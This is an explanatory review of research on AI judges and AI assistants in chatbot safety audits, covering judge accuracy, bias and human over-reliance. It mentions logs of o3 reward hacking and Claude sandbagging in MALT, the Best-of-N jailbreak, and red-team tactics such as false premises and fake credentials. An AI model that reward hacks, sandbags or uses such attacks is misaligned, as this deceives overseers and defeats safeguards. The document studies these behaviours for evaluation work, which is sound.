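Hall and Thompson have not yet tested whether a judge goes easier on models from the same company. That would be hard to test with MALT, where 44 of the roughly 98 logs with reward hacking came from OpenAI's o3 and all the prompted sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a Claude judge missed more sandbagging than an OpenAI judge, the cause could be favouritism or a judging prompt that suits OpenAI's models better. METR suspects that the prompt caused the Claude judges' poor results in its own tests.

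### The same answers, different verdicts

Gao compared red-teaming judges with human majority votes on 596 answers to harmful requests. A classifier trained for this task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were right. Flags from three general chat models were mostly more reliable, with 81% to 94% of them right, but these models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 117 answers, some of them harmless, while the chat model that caught the fewest would flag about seven.

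*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results on 6,442 answers that people had checked. When the answers came from attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One popular attack, Best-of-N, sends many variations of the same request and counts as successful if any of them works, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless answers. The paper finds that Best-of-N owes a disproportionate share of its recorded successes to such false alarms.

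Judges can also react to the style of an answer rather than its content. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite answers in different styles while keeping their meaning. When harmful answers read like stories, the share missed by three classifiers rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. Human judgements hardly changed. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two sources was safer. Adding apologetic phrases could shift a model's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones. Combining the verdicts of several models helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to these phrases.

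These two studies are from early 2025, and a later one is more reassuring. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. This barely affected most of the eight judges. Among the more vulnerable judges, text that changed only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts. The drop from 98% to 2.1% doesn't measure progress, because judges in the first study had to choose between two sources, and a small influence can decide a close choice. Asking a model to judge one answer at a time therefore seems safer than asking it which of two systems is better.

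Even 2.1% can matter if the target system rarely fails. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations and an update makes it more apologetic, the resulting change in the judge's verdicts could be larger than the failure rate itself. Zhou and colleagues also found that their judges disagreed about which target model was safest, and that the ranking was already unstable before they added any text.

### Harm that depends on context

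Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that models were unreliable at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable with overt harms such as violence. A judge needs little background knowledge to recognise a threat of violence, but advice to move a pension into a single fund may be reasonable for one person and ruinous for another. They also found that judges often disagreed about the same answer, and that the language and style of the text affected how consistent a judge was.

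Giving the judge a precise definition of harm may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that judges tend to keep applying the boundary between safe and unsafe that they learned in training, even when the prompt specifies a different one. This would be a problem for the shopping company, whose rule against medical claims covers even true ones. If the chatbot correctly states that vitamin D helps the body absorb calcium, a judge might approve the answer because it is harmless. The company should therefore test its judge on harmless answers that break the company's rules.

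In medical studies, some model judges have been too lenient and others too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author rated 50 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had rated them. All four judges accepted more answers than the stricter clinician. The paper also points out that the judges could have agreed perfectly with one another and still been wrong. Adding more judges would therefore not have solved the problem.

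*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians' ratings of conversations about suicide with GPT-4o's and found the opposite tendency. In the most common kind of disagreement, the clinicians thought the chatbot had followed best practice, while GPT-4o rated the potential for harm as high. An auditor can't correct for both tendencies with a general rule such as "judges are too strict".

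GPT-4o was also very consistent in that study, with a self-agreement score of 0.98 over five runs, where 1 is perfect. Repeating a judgement therefore gives almost no information about whether it is correct.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) offers one possible reason why model judges disagree with experts. Its judges agreed well with people on whether a reply refused a request and whether it pointed the user to outside help. They agreed less on whether the reply had a sound basis in psychology, where the chosen judge's scores were 0.56 points higher than one human rater's and 0.94 higher than another's. The paper suggests that the people applied their general knowledge of psychological theory, while the judge relied on what was in the query. If so, including the relevant theory in the prompt might help.

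### Do people judge any better?

Most of these studies treat human labels as the correct answer, so a model judge can match people but never beat them, even though people also make mistakes and disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 answers about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality they were rating, below the usual minimum acceptable level of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had different views about what a good answer should do, such as how directive it should be. Averaging their scores would have hidden this disagreement.

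A fairer test is whether a model judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, found that clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 and that their agreement with model judges was at least as high. This is the best evidence here that a model can stand in for an expert on a sensitive question.

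The VERA-MH team got this result after narrowing the questions in its rubric and putting them in a fixed order. The psychiatrists also shared a rubric, but it left more to their judgement. Narrow questions seem to help both people and models, but they can also leave out the things experts disagree about. High agreement therefore shows that the raters applied the rubric in the same way, but the rubric may still miss something that matters.

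People are also worse at finding things that are rare. Voss describes a 2005 *Nature* paper by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when these were common and 30% or more when they were rare, even after a warning about the effect. A judge that assesses each log in a separate prompt shouldn't have this problem, because the prompt doesn't show how many clean logs came before.

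If people missed 30% of the misconduct in the earlier example, they would find 70 of the 100 bad logs, while the judge would find 98. But searching images is different from reading logs, and a careful reader would probably raise far fewer false alarms than the judge's 495. The judge could also make the reader's task easier, provided the reader still takes its flags seriously, because one in six flagged logs would contain misconduct, compared with one in a hundred of all logs.

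A model judge therefore looks most useful when there are many logs, the failure is rare and leaves visible traces, and people can agree on what counts as a failure. When experts disagree about that, replacing them with a model judge means adopting one of their possible answers without anyone having to defend it.

### When the judge resembles the target

Auditors often use a judge that comes from the same family as the target system, or even the same model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether this affects the verdicts. They first needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions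 and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance. The measure they built on is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

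Goel and colleagues then had 39 models answer 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. In general, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

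A judge model can accept a wrong answer without favouring the model that gave it. If both models learned the same wrong fact and the judge has no answer key, it will accept the answer, as it would from an unrelated model. The auditor misses the failure whether the cause is favouritism or a shared error.

Some studies do find that models favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds this bias even when judging models mark answers against detailed criteria. One proposed explanation is that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. But the bias remained when texts were equally predictable, clearly for programming tasks and only slightly for health questions. The bias was stronger when the judging model correctly identified an answer as its own.

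*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge an action more leniently if the conversation presents it as their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, which are the cases an auditor most wants to catch. Auditors can reduce this risk by giving the log to the judging model in a new conversation, and by not asking the model that produced the log to review it.

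*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that earlier studies often mistook real differences in quality for self-preference. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. The bias is therefore probably real but smaller than some early figures suggest. METR investigators noticed a related problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read other OpenAI agents' logs. The model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading.

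Using a judge from another company avoids the most direct form of self-preference, but it may not avoid shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This weakens the case for using several judges. Three judges that each miss 10% of failures would all miss the same failure only once in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they all missed the same ones.

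That comparison used older models that anyone can download and questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how often today's best judges share a target's mistakes about safety. The shopping company can roughly estimate this for its own product by asking a pharmacist to find a few dozen wrong answers from the chatbot and checking how many the judge flags. The pharmacist should choose the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, because a sample drawn from flagged conversations would contain only failures the judge had already caught.

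## What do auditors gain, and what do they stop doing, with an AI assistant?

An assistant model can increase the number of failures an auditor reports by suggesting test prompts that make the target system fail more often, or by convincing the auditor that an answer is a failure. Better prompts are clearly useful, but changing the auditor's verdict is useful only if the assistant is right. Park and colleagues gave 71 students both kinds of help at once, so interpreting their results requires separating the two effects.

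### Twelve minutes with help and twelve without

The students were taking a course at an American university, and most had never tried red-teaming. In February 2026 they tested a shopping chatbot in class, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first, which keeps practice from favouring either session. Each student chose products to ask about, looked for as many failures as possible and submitted a report on each conversation.

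In the assisted session, a student could describe a shopper, a product and the types of failure to look for. The Scenario Generator then returned three messages, each using a different attack strategy, with a sentence about what each might expose. One strategy hides a false claim inside a question. For example, a parent says melatonin gummies are completely safe and asks how many to give a six-year-old every night. Another treats something dangerous as routine, such as running a propane heater in a sealed garage.

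When the student ended the conversation, the Detector checked the transcript and labelled any failure with one of eight types, such as bias or invented facts, and a risk level from low to critical. The Report Generator then wrote three or four sentences based on the transcript and the Detector's verdict. The student could change the wording, the failure type, the severity and the verdict before submitting the report.

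All three jobs are "augmented" in the scheme described earlier, so the students had the final say. Park and colleagues developed that scheme from previous studies of how people audit and 15 meetings with three practitioners.

### More failures and more strategies

The students recorded far more failures with help:

| Test prompts | Sent | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided session | 248 | 11 | 4.4% |
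| Assisted session, written by the student | 132 | 17 | 12.9% |
| Assisted session, from the Scenario Generator | 178 | 34 | 19.1% |
| Assisted session, all | 310 | 51 | 16.5% |

The average of students' individual attack success rates rose similarly, from 4.0% without assistance to 14.2% with it. The class recorded one successful attack for every 77 minutes of unaided work and one for every 17 minutes of assisted work.

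Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, and six had a lower one. The other 35, almost half the class, had no successes in either session. Students sent only about four prompts each per session, so a single success could raise their rate from zero to 25%. The class totals are therefore more informative than any one student's result.

Students also tried more attack strategies with help (an average of 3.3, compared with 2.5 without it) and asked about more product categories. Much of this increase came from sending more prompts in the same 12 minutes, since they tried almost as many different strategies per prompt without help (0.72) as with it (0.76). The Scenario Generator also added some variety by design, because its instructions required a different strategy for each of its three suggestions.

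Even without help, at least one student had tried each strategy and looked for each type of failure, so the class as a whole covered no new categories with the assistant. But only two students had tried claiming a professional qualification to get around the chatbot's rules, and only two had tried to extract private information. With help, at least four students tried each strategy. An audit with 71 people may not need this help, because somebody will probably think of each approach. It would matter more to the shopping company in the earlier example, which has one employee to test its chatbot.

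### When suggestions helped and when they got in the way

The 71 students could choose whether to use the Scenario Generator's suggestions. Of these, 33 sent only generated prompts, 21 sent only their own, and 17 sent both. In a survey afterwards, 24 said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while 10 thought their own prompts were more creative or effective.

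Six participants described anchoring on the AI's suggestions. One noticed that after sending a few generated prompts, they began writing their own in a similar style. Another wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. A third found the suggestions very helpful when they were short of ideas but of little use when they were already pursuing one.

Six people is probably an undercount, because people may not notice that they are anchored. The students' comments suggest a simple precaution of writing down a few ideas before asking for suggestions. Park and colleagues did not test this, and 12 minutes leaves little time for it.

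### Did the chatbot really fail more often?

An attack counted as successful if the student concluded that it had worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracted that conclusion from each student's reflections and final report, with instructions to treat ambiguous cases as successes. Only the students judged the chatbot's answers. In the assisted session, they wrote their reports after seeing the Detector's assessment, so it could have changed what they considered a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each conversation came from.

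Prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time in the unaided session and 12.9% in the assisted one. If all prompts in the assisted session had succeeded at that 12.9% rate, about 70% of the overall rise would still have occurred, so better prompts from the Scenario Generator can't directly account for most of it. The difference in success rate between generated and self-written prompts in the assisted session was small enough to be due to chance.

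Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the generated examples and then wrote better prompts themselves. One student said this became easier with practice. But only the assisted session included the Detector, which could have had the same effect on the figures by making students more willing to call an answer a failure. The students who wrote their own prompts despite having help may also have been more capable. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

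An experiment on labelling text shows how much a model's suggestions can change people's verdicts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers decide which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The main set had 200 excerpts about vaccines and COVID-19, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

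People chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they saw them, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. People applied one label, for those who based their decision on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

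The assisted workers were not necessarily wrong, because the themes were a matter of interpretation. But whether a chatbot's supplement advice is a failure can also be a matter of interpretation, and the students in Park and colleagues' study had even less time. An effect of this size could explain much of that study's result.

The assistant and the target were both Gemini 2.5 models, so the Scenario Generator may have been unusually good at finding the target's weaknesses, or it may have missed the ones they share. The Detector could also have been too lenient toward a related model, but it flagged almost nine turns in ten, so leniency was evidently not its main problem. A study with assistants and targets from different companies would show whether the gain is specific to this pairing.

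One expert could check the students' verdicts directly by judging all the chatbot's answers without seeing the Detector's assessments. The two sessions produced only 558 prompts, so this would take about nine hours at a minute each.

### How 275 flags fit with 51 successes

The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted turns, but only 51 turns counted as successful attacks. Students therefore judged that the chatbot had not failed on at least 224 of the flagged turns. If the students were right, at most 19% of the Detector's flags were correct.

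This is compatible with another of Park and colleagues' results, that students entered the same failure type as the Detector on 264 of the 275 flagged turns (96%). A student can enter a failure type without concluding that the chatbot failed. Suppose a student asks which supplement could replace a prescribed medicine, and the chatbot advises seeing a doctor. The student might leave the Detector's label, "Safety", to describe what they were testing for, and still report that the chatbot handled the request well.

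The severity ratings support this reading. Students rated 133 assisted turns high or critical, but at least 82 of those turns had no successful attack. The same gap appeared without the Detector, where students rated 35 turns high or critical but recorded only 11 successes.

Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without editing them, and the Report Generator received the Detector's verdict as input when it wrote those drafts. If the drafts had followed the Detector, they should have described far more than 51 failures. Perhaps many drafts described a proper refusal despite the flag, or perhaps GPT-5.2 misread some of the reports. Park and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

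The 96% therefore overstates how much students deferred to the Detector on the main question of whether the chatbot failed. It does show that they rarely changed the Detector's classification, which also matters because practitioners see the results grouped by failure type.

### What the students stopped doing

The clearest change was in the writing. Reports had a median length of 52 words with AI help and 16 without, and most of the extra words came from drafts that nobody edited. One student felt more connected to the reports from the session without AI and said that, with AI, they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

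Students also rated 43% of assisted turns high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unaided ones. Their ratings matched the Detector's risk level on 81% of flagged turns. The Detector may not be the only cause of the higher ratings, since the generated prompts may have covered more dangerous subjects. A company that ranks problems by severity would get a very different list from the assisted session than from the unaided one.

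None of this proves over-reliance, since a student may read a draft carefully, find it accurate and leave it unedited. Park and colleagues did not measure how long students spent reading the drafts or how many errors they missed. The students also had a reason to hurry, because they had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could and nobody would act on their reports the next day. A professional who has to defend a report might edit more.

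Some students resisted the Detector. One complained that it "wanted to over report", and another that it flagged safe conversations for trivial reasons. Others were grateful that it caught failures they would have missed. Both groups may be right, because a detector that flags nearly everything will also catch most real failures.

Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people something to reason about and help that does part of the reasoning for them. With the Scenario Generator, students still had to find out what the chatbot would do, while the Detector and the Report Generator gave them a finished judgement to approve. This fits how the students used the tools, since more than half wrote at least some of their own prompts but very few rewrote a report.

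### What the people who receive the findings wanted

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems or oversee their risks. Each spent about an hour trying the tools and exploring a dashboard of the students' results. All four work at or with the same e-commerce platform, and three of the researchers work at eBay, so the practitioners' wishes may reflect the habits of one industry.

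Four people disagreed about what to look at first, so a single ranked list from an AI assistant would have suited at most one of them. One started with the most common type of failure, and another put severity before frequency. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. The fourth wanted to know who the auditors had been and what the broad label "safety" covered.

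They agreed more about what should happen after a finding. They wanted to fix the problem, rerun the same attack and compare the results, which requires a record of the whole conversation and its context. Park and colleagues add that the record should show which parts a model wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the target and the assistants were in use. Without these details, auditors may be unable to tell whether a drop in failures after an update came from a better chatbot or a less strict Detector.

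The practitioners also wanted to evaluate the assistants themselves. They asked when the attack strategies had last been updated and whether these reflected current techniques. One worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages" and wanted a setting to make them more varied. Another described the job as managing red-teaming agents instead of doing the red-teaming. Some feared that companies would treat the assistant as a first step towards replacing human auditors.

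### Is the pair better than either alone?

Park and colleagues compared assisted people with unaided people, but not with the assistant working alone, although the Scenario Generator and the Detector could have tested the chatbot without a student. The study therefore can't show whether the students added anything to the model's work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

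Two of their examples come from the same research team, with the same experimental design:

| Share correct | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and involving them made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, and people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an auditor who knows the subject will get more from a detector than a beginner.

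The results also depended on the type of task. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and slightly better when they created something (*g* = 0.19), although that gain, taken alone, could be due to chance. Writing test prompts resembles the creative tasks, and deciding whether an answer is a failure resembles choosing between fixed options, so these results give some independent support to Park and colleagues' distinction between the Scenario Generator and the Detector.

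Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain.

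Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, the close match with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand, makes the main result more believable.

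### Making people think first

If people accept a model's answers too easily, one remedy is a cognitive forcing function, which makes them think before they see or accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 online workers. Each worker picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

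In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once with an explanation, sometimes with a confidence score. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The share of people who picked the right ingredient to remove was:

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
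| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the advice was wrong, only 8% of people who saw it with an explanation answered correctly, compared with about half of those working alone. The forcing designs recovered about half of that loss. They cut the share who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%, with no clear difference between the three designs. For the complete answer, including the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

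The forcing designs did not change overall accuracy, so they were worth using mainly when following a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one, as is often the case in an audit. People found these designs more complex, and the ones that best helped them resist wrong advice tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the complete answer than people who don't, though both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

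Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on generated text, which is closer to a drafted audit report. Their 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft written by GPT-4o for each of five tasks. Three of the drafts contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

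People who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who were asked "what if" questions accepted the most, but neither group differed clearly from people who were asked no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, questions about assumptions were even associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their results don't establish that this works better than asking nothing. The results do show that an audit team shouldn't choose a safeguard by asking auditors which one they find useful.

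### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to change what the assistant shows. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

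The researchers focused on the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. It was right on only about 60% of these, so many of its verdicts could have misled people. Seeing the assistant's search results and quotations without its verdict raised people's average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the hidden verdict was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

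People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the assistant was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with no reasoning or confidence score did not cause clear over-reliance. Over-reliance seems to come from combining a verdict with something that makes it persuasive. Park and colleagues' Detector gave its verdict with an explanation and a risk level, which is close to that combination.

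Withholding the assistant's verdict therefore means that people learn less from the assistant when it is right. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of help worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. Evidence alone is best suited to cases where the assistant is less confident.

Evidence also has to be easier to check than the original question is to answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. If the shopping chatbot claims that a charger suits a laptop, the assistant could put the manufacturer's specification beside the claim, and the auditor could compare them in seconds. No such document can settle whether a sales pitch is manipulative.

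The benefit didn't last in the Google DeepMind experiments. By a later round, workers from the same pool had raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than having no help. Most of Park and colleagues' students were beginners, so their gains might also shrink with experience. The shopping company could check whether its auditor still benefits by hiding the assistant's output on a random tenth of conversations, then asking a second person to judge those and a sample of the assisted ones. If the auditor does as well without the assistant, the company should change the help or remove it.

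## Does AI help make auditors' findings more alike?

In a hypothetical example, ten auditors test a chatbot without help. Each finds three failures, and because a few people find the same ones, their 30 reports describe 24 distinct failures. Another ten auditors use an assistant model and find five failures each, but their 50 reports overlap so heavily that they describe only 18 distinct failures. Each auditor in the second group finds more failures than anyone in the first, yet the company learns of six fewer distinct failures.

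Results for individual auditors therefore can't settle whether AI help causes homogenisation.

Overlap does have some value, because a company has more reason to think customers will run into a failure if two auditors find it independently. The second report adds much less if the same suggestion led both auditors to the failure. Overlap can also extend across companies. The shopping company in the earlier example has only one auditor, but it and its competitors may all miss the same failures if they test their chatbots with the same assistant.

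### What groups of testers found

Very little of the evidence comes from audits. In a study by Park and colleagues, 71 students collectively tried every attack strategy both with and without AI help, but the help raised the median number of students trying a given strategy from 10 to 21.5. The study leaves open whether auditors become more alike over time. In the brainstorming workshops, raters scored each entry separately for novelty, so the scores don't show whether different teams listed the same entries. Most of the other evidence concerns metaphors, stories, product ideas and one-word answers, so applying it to audits is an extrapolation.

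The closest direct test comes from computer security. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to break into identical copies of a computer network. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model.

| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
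| Distinct findings in the group | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that the other group missed | 58 | 16 |

Findings overlapped more among people who used the model. The twenty people in that group averaged 15.3 findings each, or about 306 in total, so each distinct finding turned up about three times, compared with fewer than two times in the other group. Yu and colleagues also report that people using the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network. But the group with the model still covered two thirds more than the group without it, the opposite of what happened to the ten imaginary auditors. Some extra overlap is unavoidable when people find more of the weaknesses in a single network.

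Of the 16 findings that only unaided people made, 11 were high or critical severity. This does not by itself show that a company should keep some of its testers unaided, because any two groups of twenty would probably each find something the other missed, and another twenty people with the model might have found those 16 too. A better test would compare twenty aided people with a mixed team of ten aided and ten unaided.

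The result may not apply to chatbots. A network has a limited number of weaknesses, and a tester can usually demonstrate that a break-in worked. A chatbot can fail in far more ways, so an AI assistant could more easily steer testers towards the same small set of failures.

### Measuring how similar texts are

Yu and colleagues could count distinct findings because each consisted of a particular machine, a weak point and a result. Stories and ideas have no such labels, so researchers usually compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers that Farsight used to find related news reports. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

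similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two texts. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but if they had only two, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. To score a whole group of texts, researchers average the similarity over all pairs, or compare each text with the average of the others.

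This measure does not separate what a text claims from how it is written. Suppose one auditor reports that the chatbot told a customer a capsule would lower her blood pressure, and another reports that it told a customer a charger would fit his laptop. If the same assistant drafted both reports, they may have nearly the same structure and wording, and so a high similarity, even though the failures are unrelated. Two people can also describe one failure in such different words that it looks like two. To measure how much its findings overlap, an audit team should have someone group them by failure and count the groups.

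### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

If models tend to give everyone the same suggestions, auditors who use them could easily end up with the same findings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this tendency with questions that have many good answers. They collected about 26,000 such questions from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times, on settings that allow a lot of randomness.

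Jiang and colleagues found that models often gave similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8. Different models also answered alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Giving each auditor an assistant from a different company may therefore add less variety than an audit team expects.

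Jiang and colleagues also paired answers at random from the whole collection to show what a low score looks like. Those pairs scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost anything would look homogeneous next to random pairs, such as an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same question share its subject, vocabulary and format, even if their ideas are completely different. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore propose a stricter baseline based on the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

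Schaeffer and colleagues calculated this baseline from the answers of 43 of the original models. They sorted answers by idea in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read and label a sample. With the embedding groups, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. With Claude's labels, the median was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share in the stricter baseline, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

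The two teams also disagree about the original study's main example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters on a map of the embeddings, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors from the 43 original models they had data for, 90.2% of the answers included a river and only 3.3% included weaving. The rest used many other images. This corrects the description of two clusters, but the answers still varied little, since nine in ten shared a metaphor. Newer models' answers were only slightly more varied, with a river in 80.5% of 750 answers.

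The scattered answers suggest that models can produce alternatives without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify about doubled.

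In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. They also say that part of the solution is to change how people use models, as well as how models are trained. The two teams still disagree, mainly about how large the effect is and whether models are any less varied than people. Neither team has comparable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

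### Are people more varied?

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were less varied in all five, though the difference ranged from small to very large. Both models are now old.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models' answers without embeddings by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

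For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published records of people's first answers. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. But a broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

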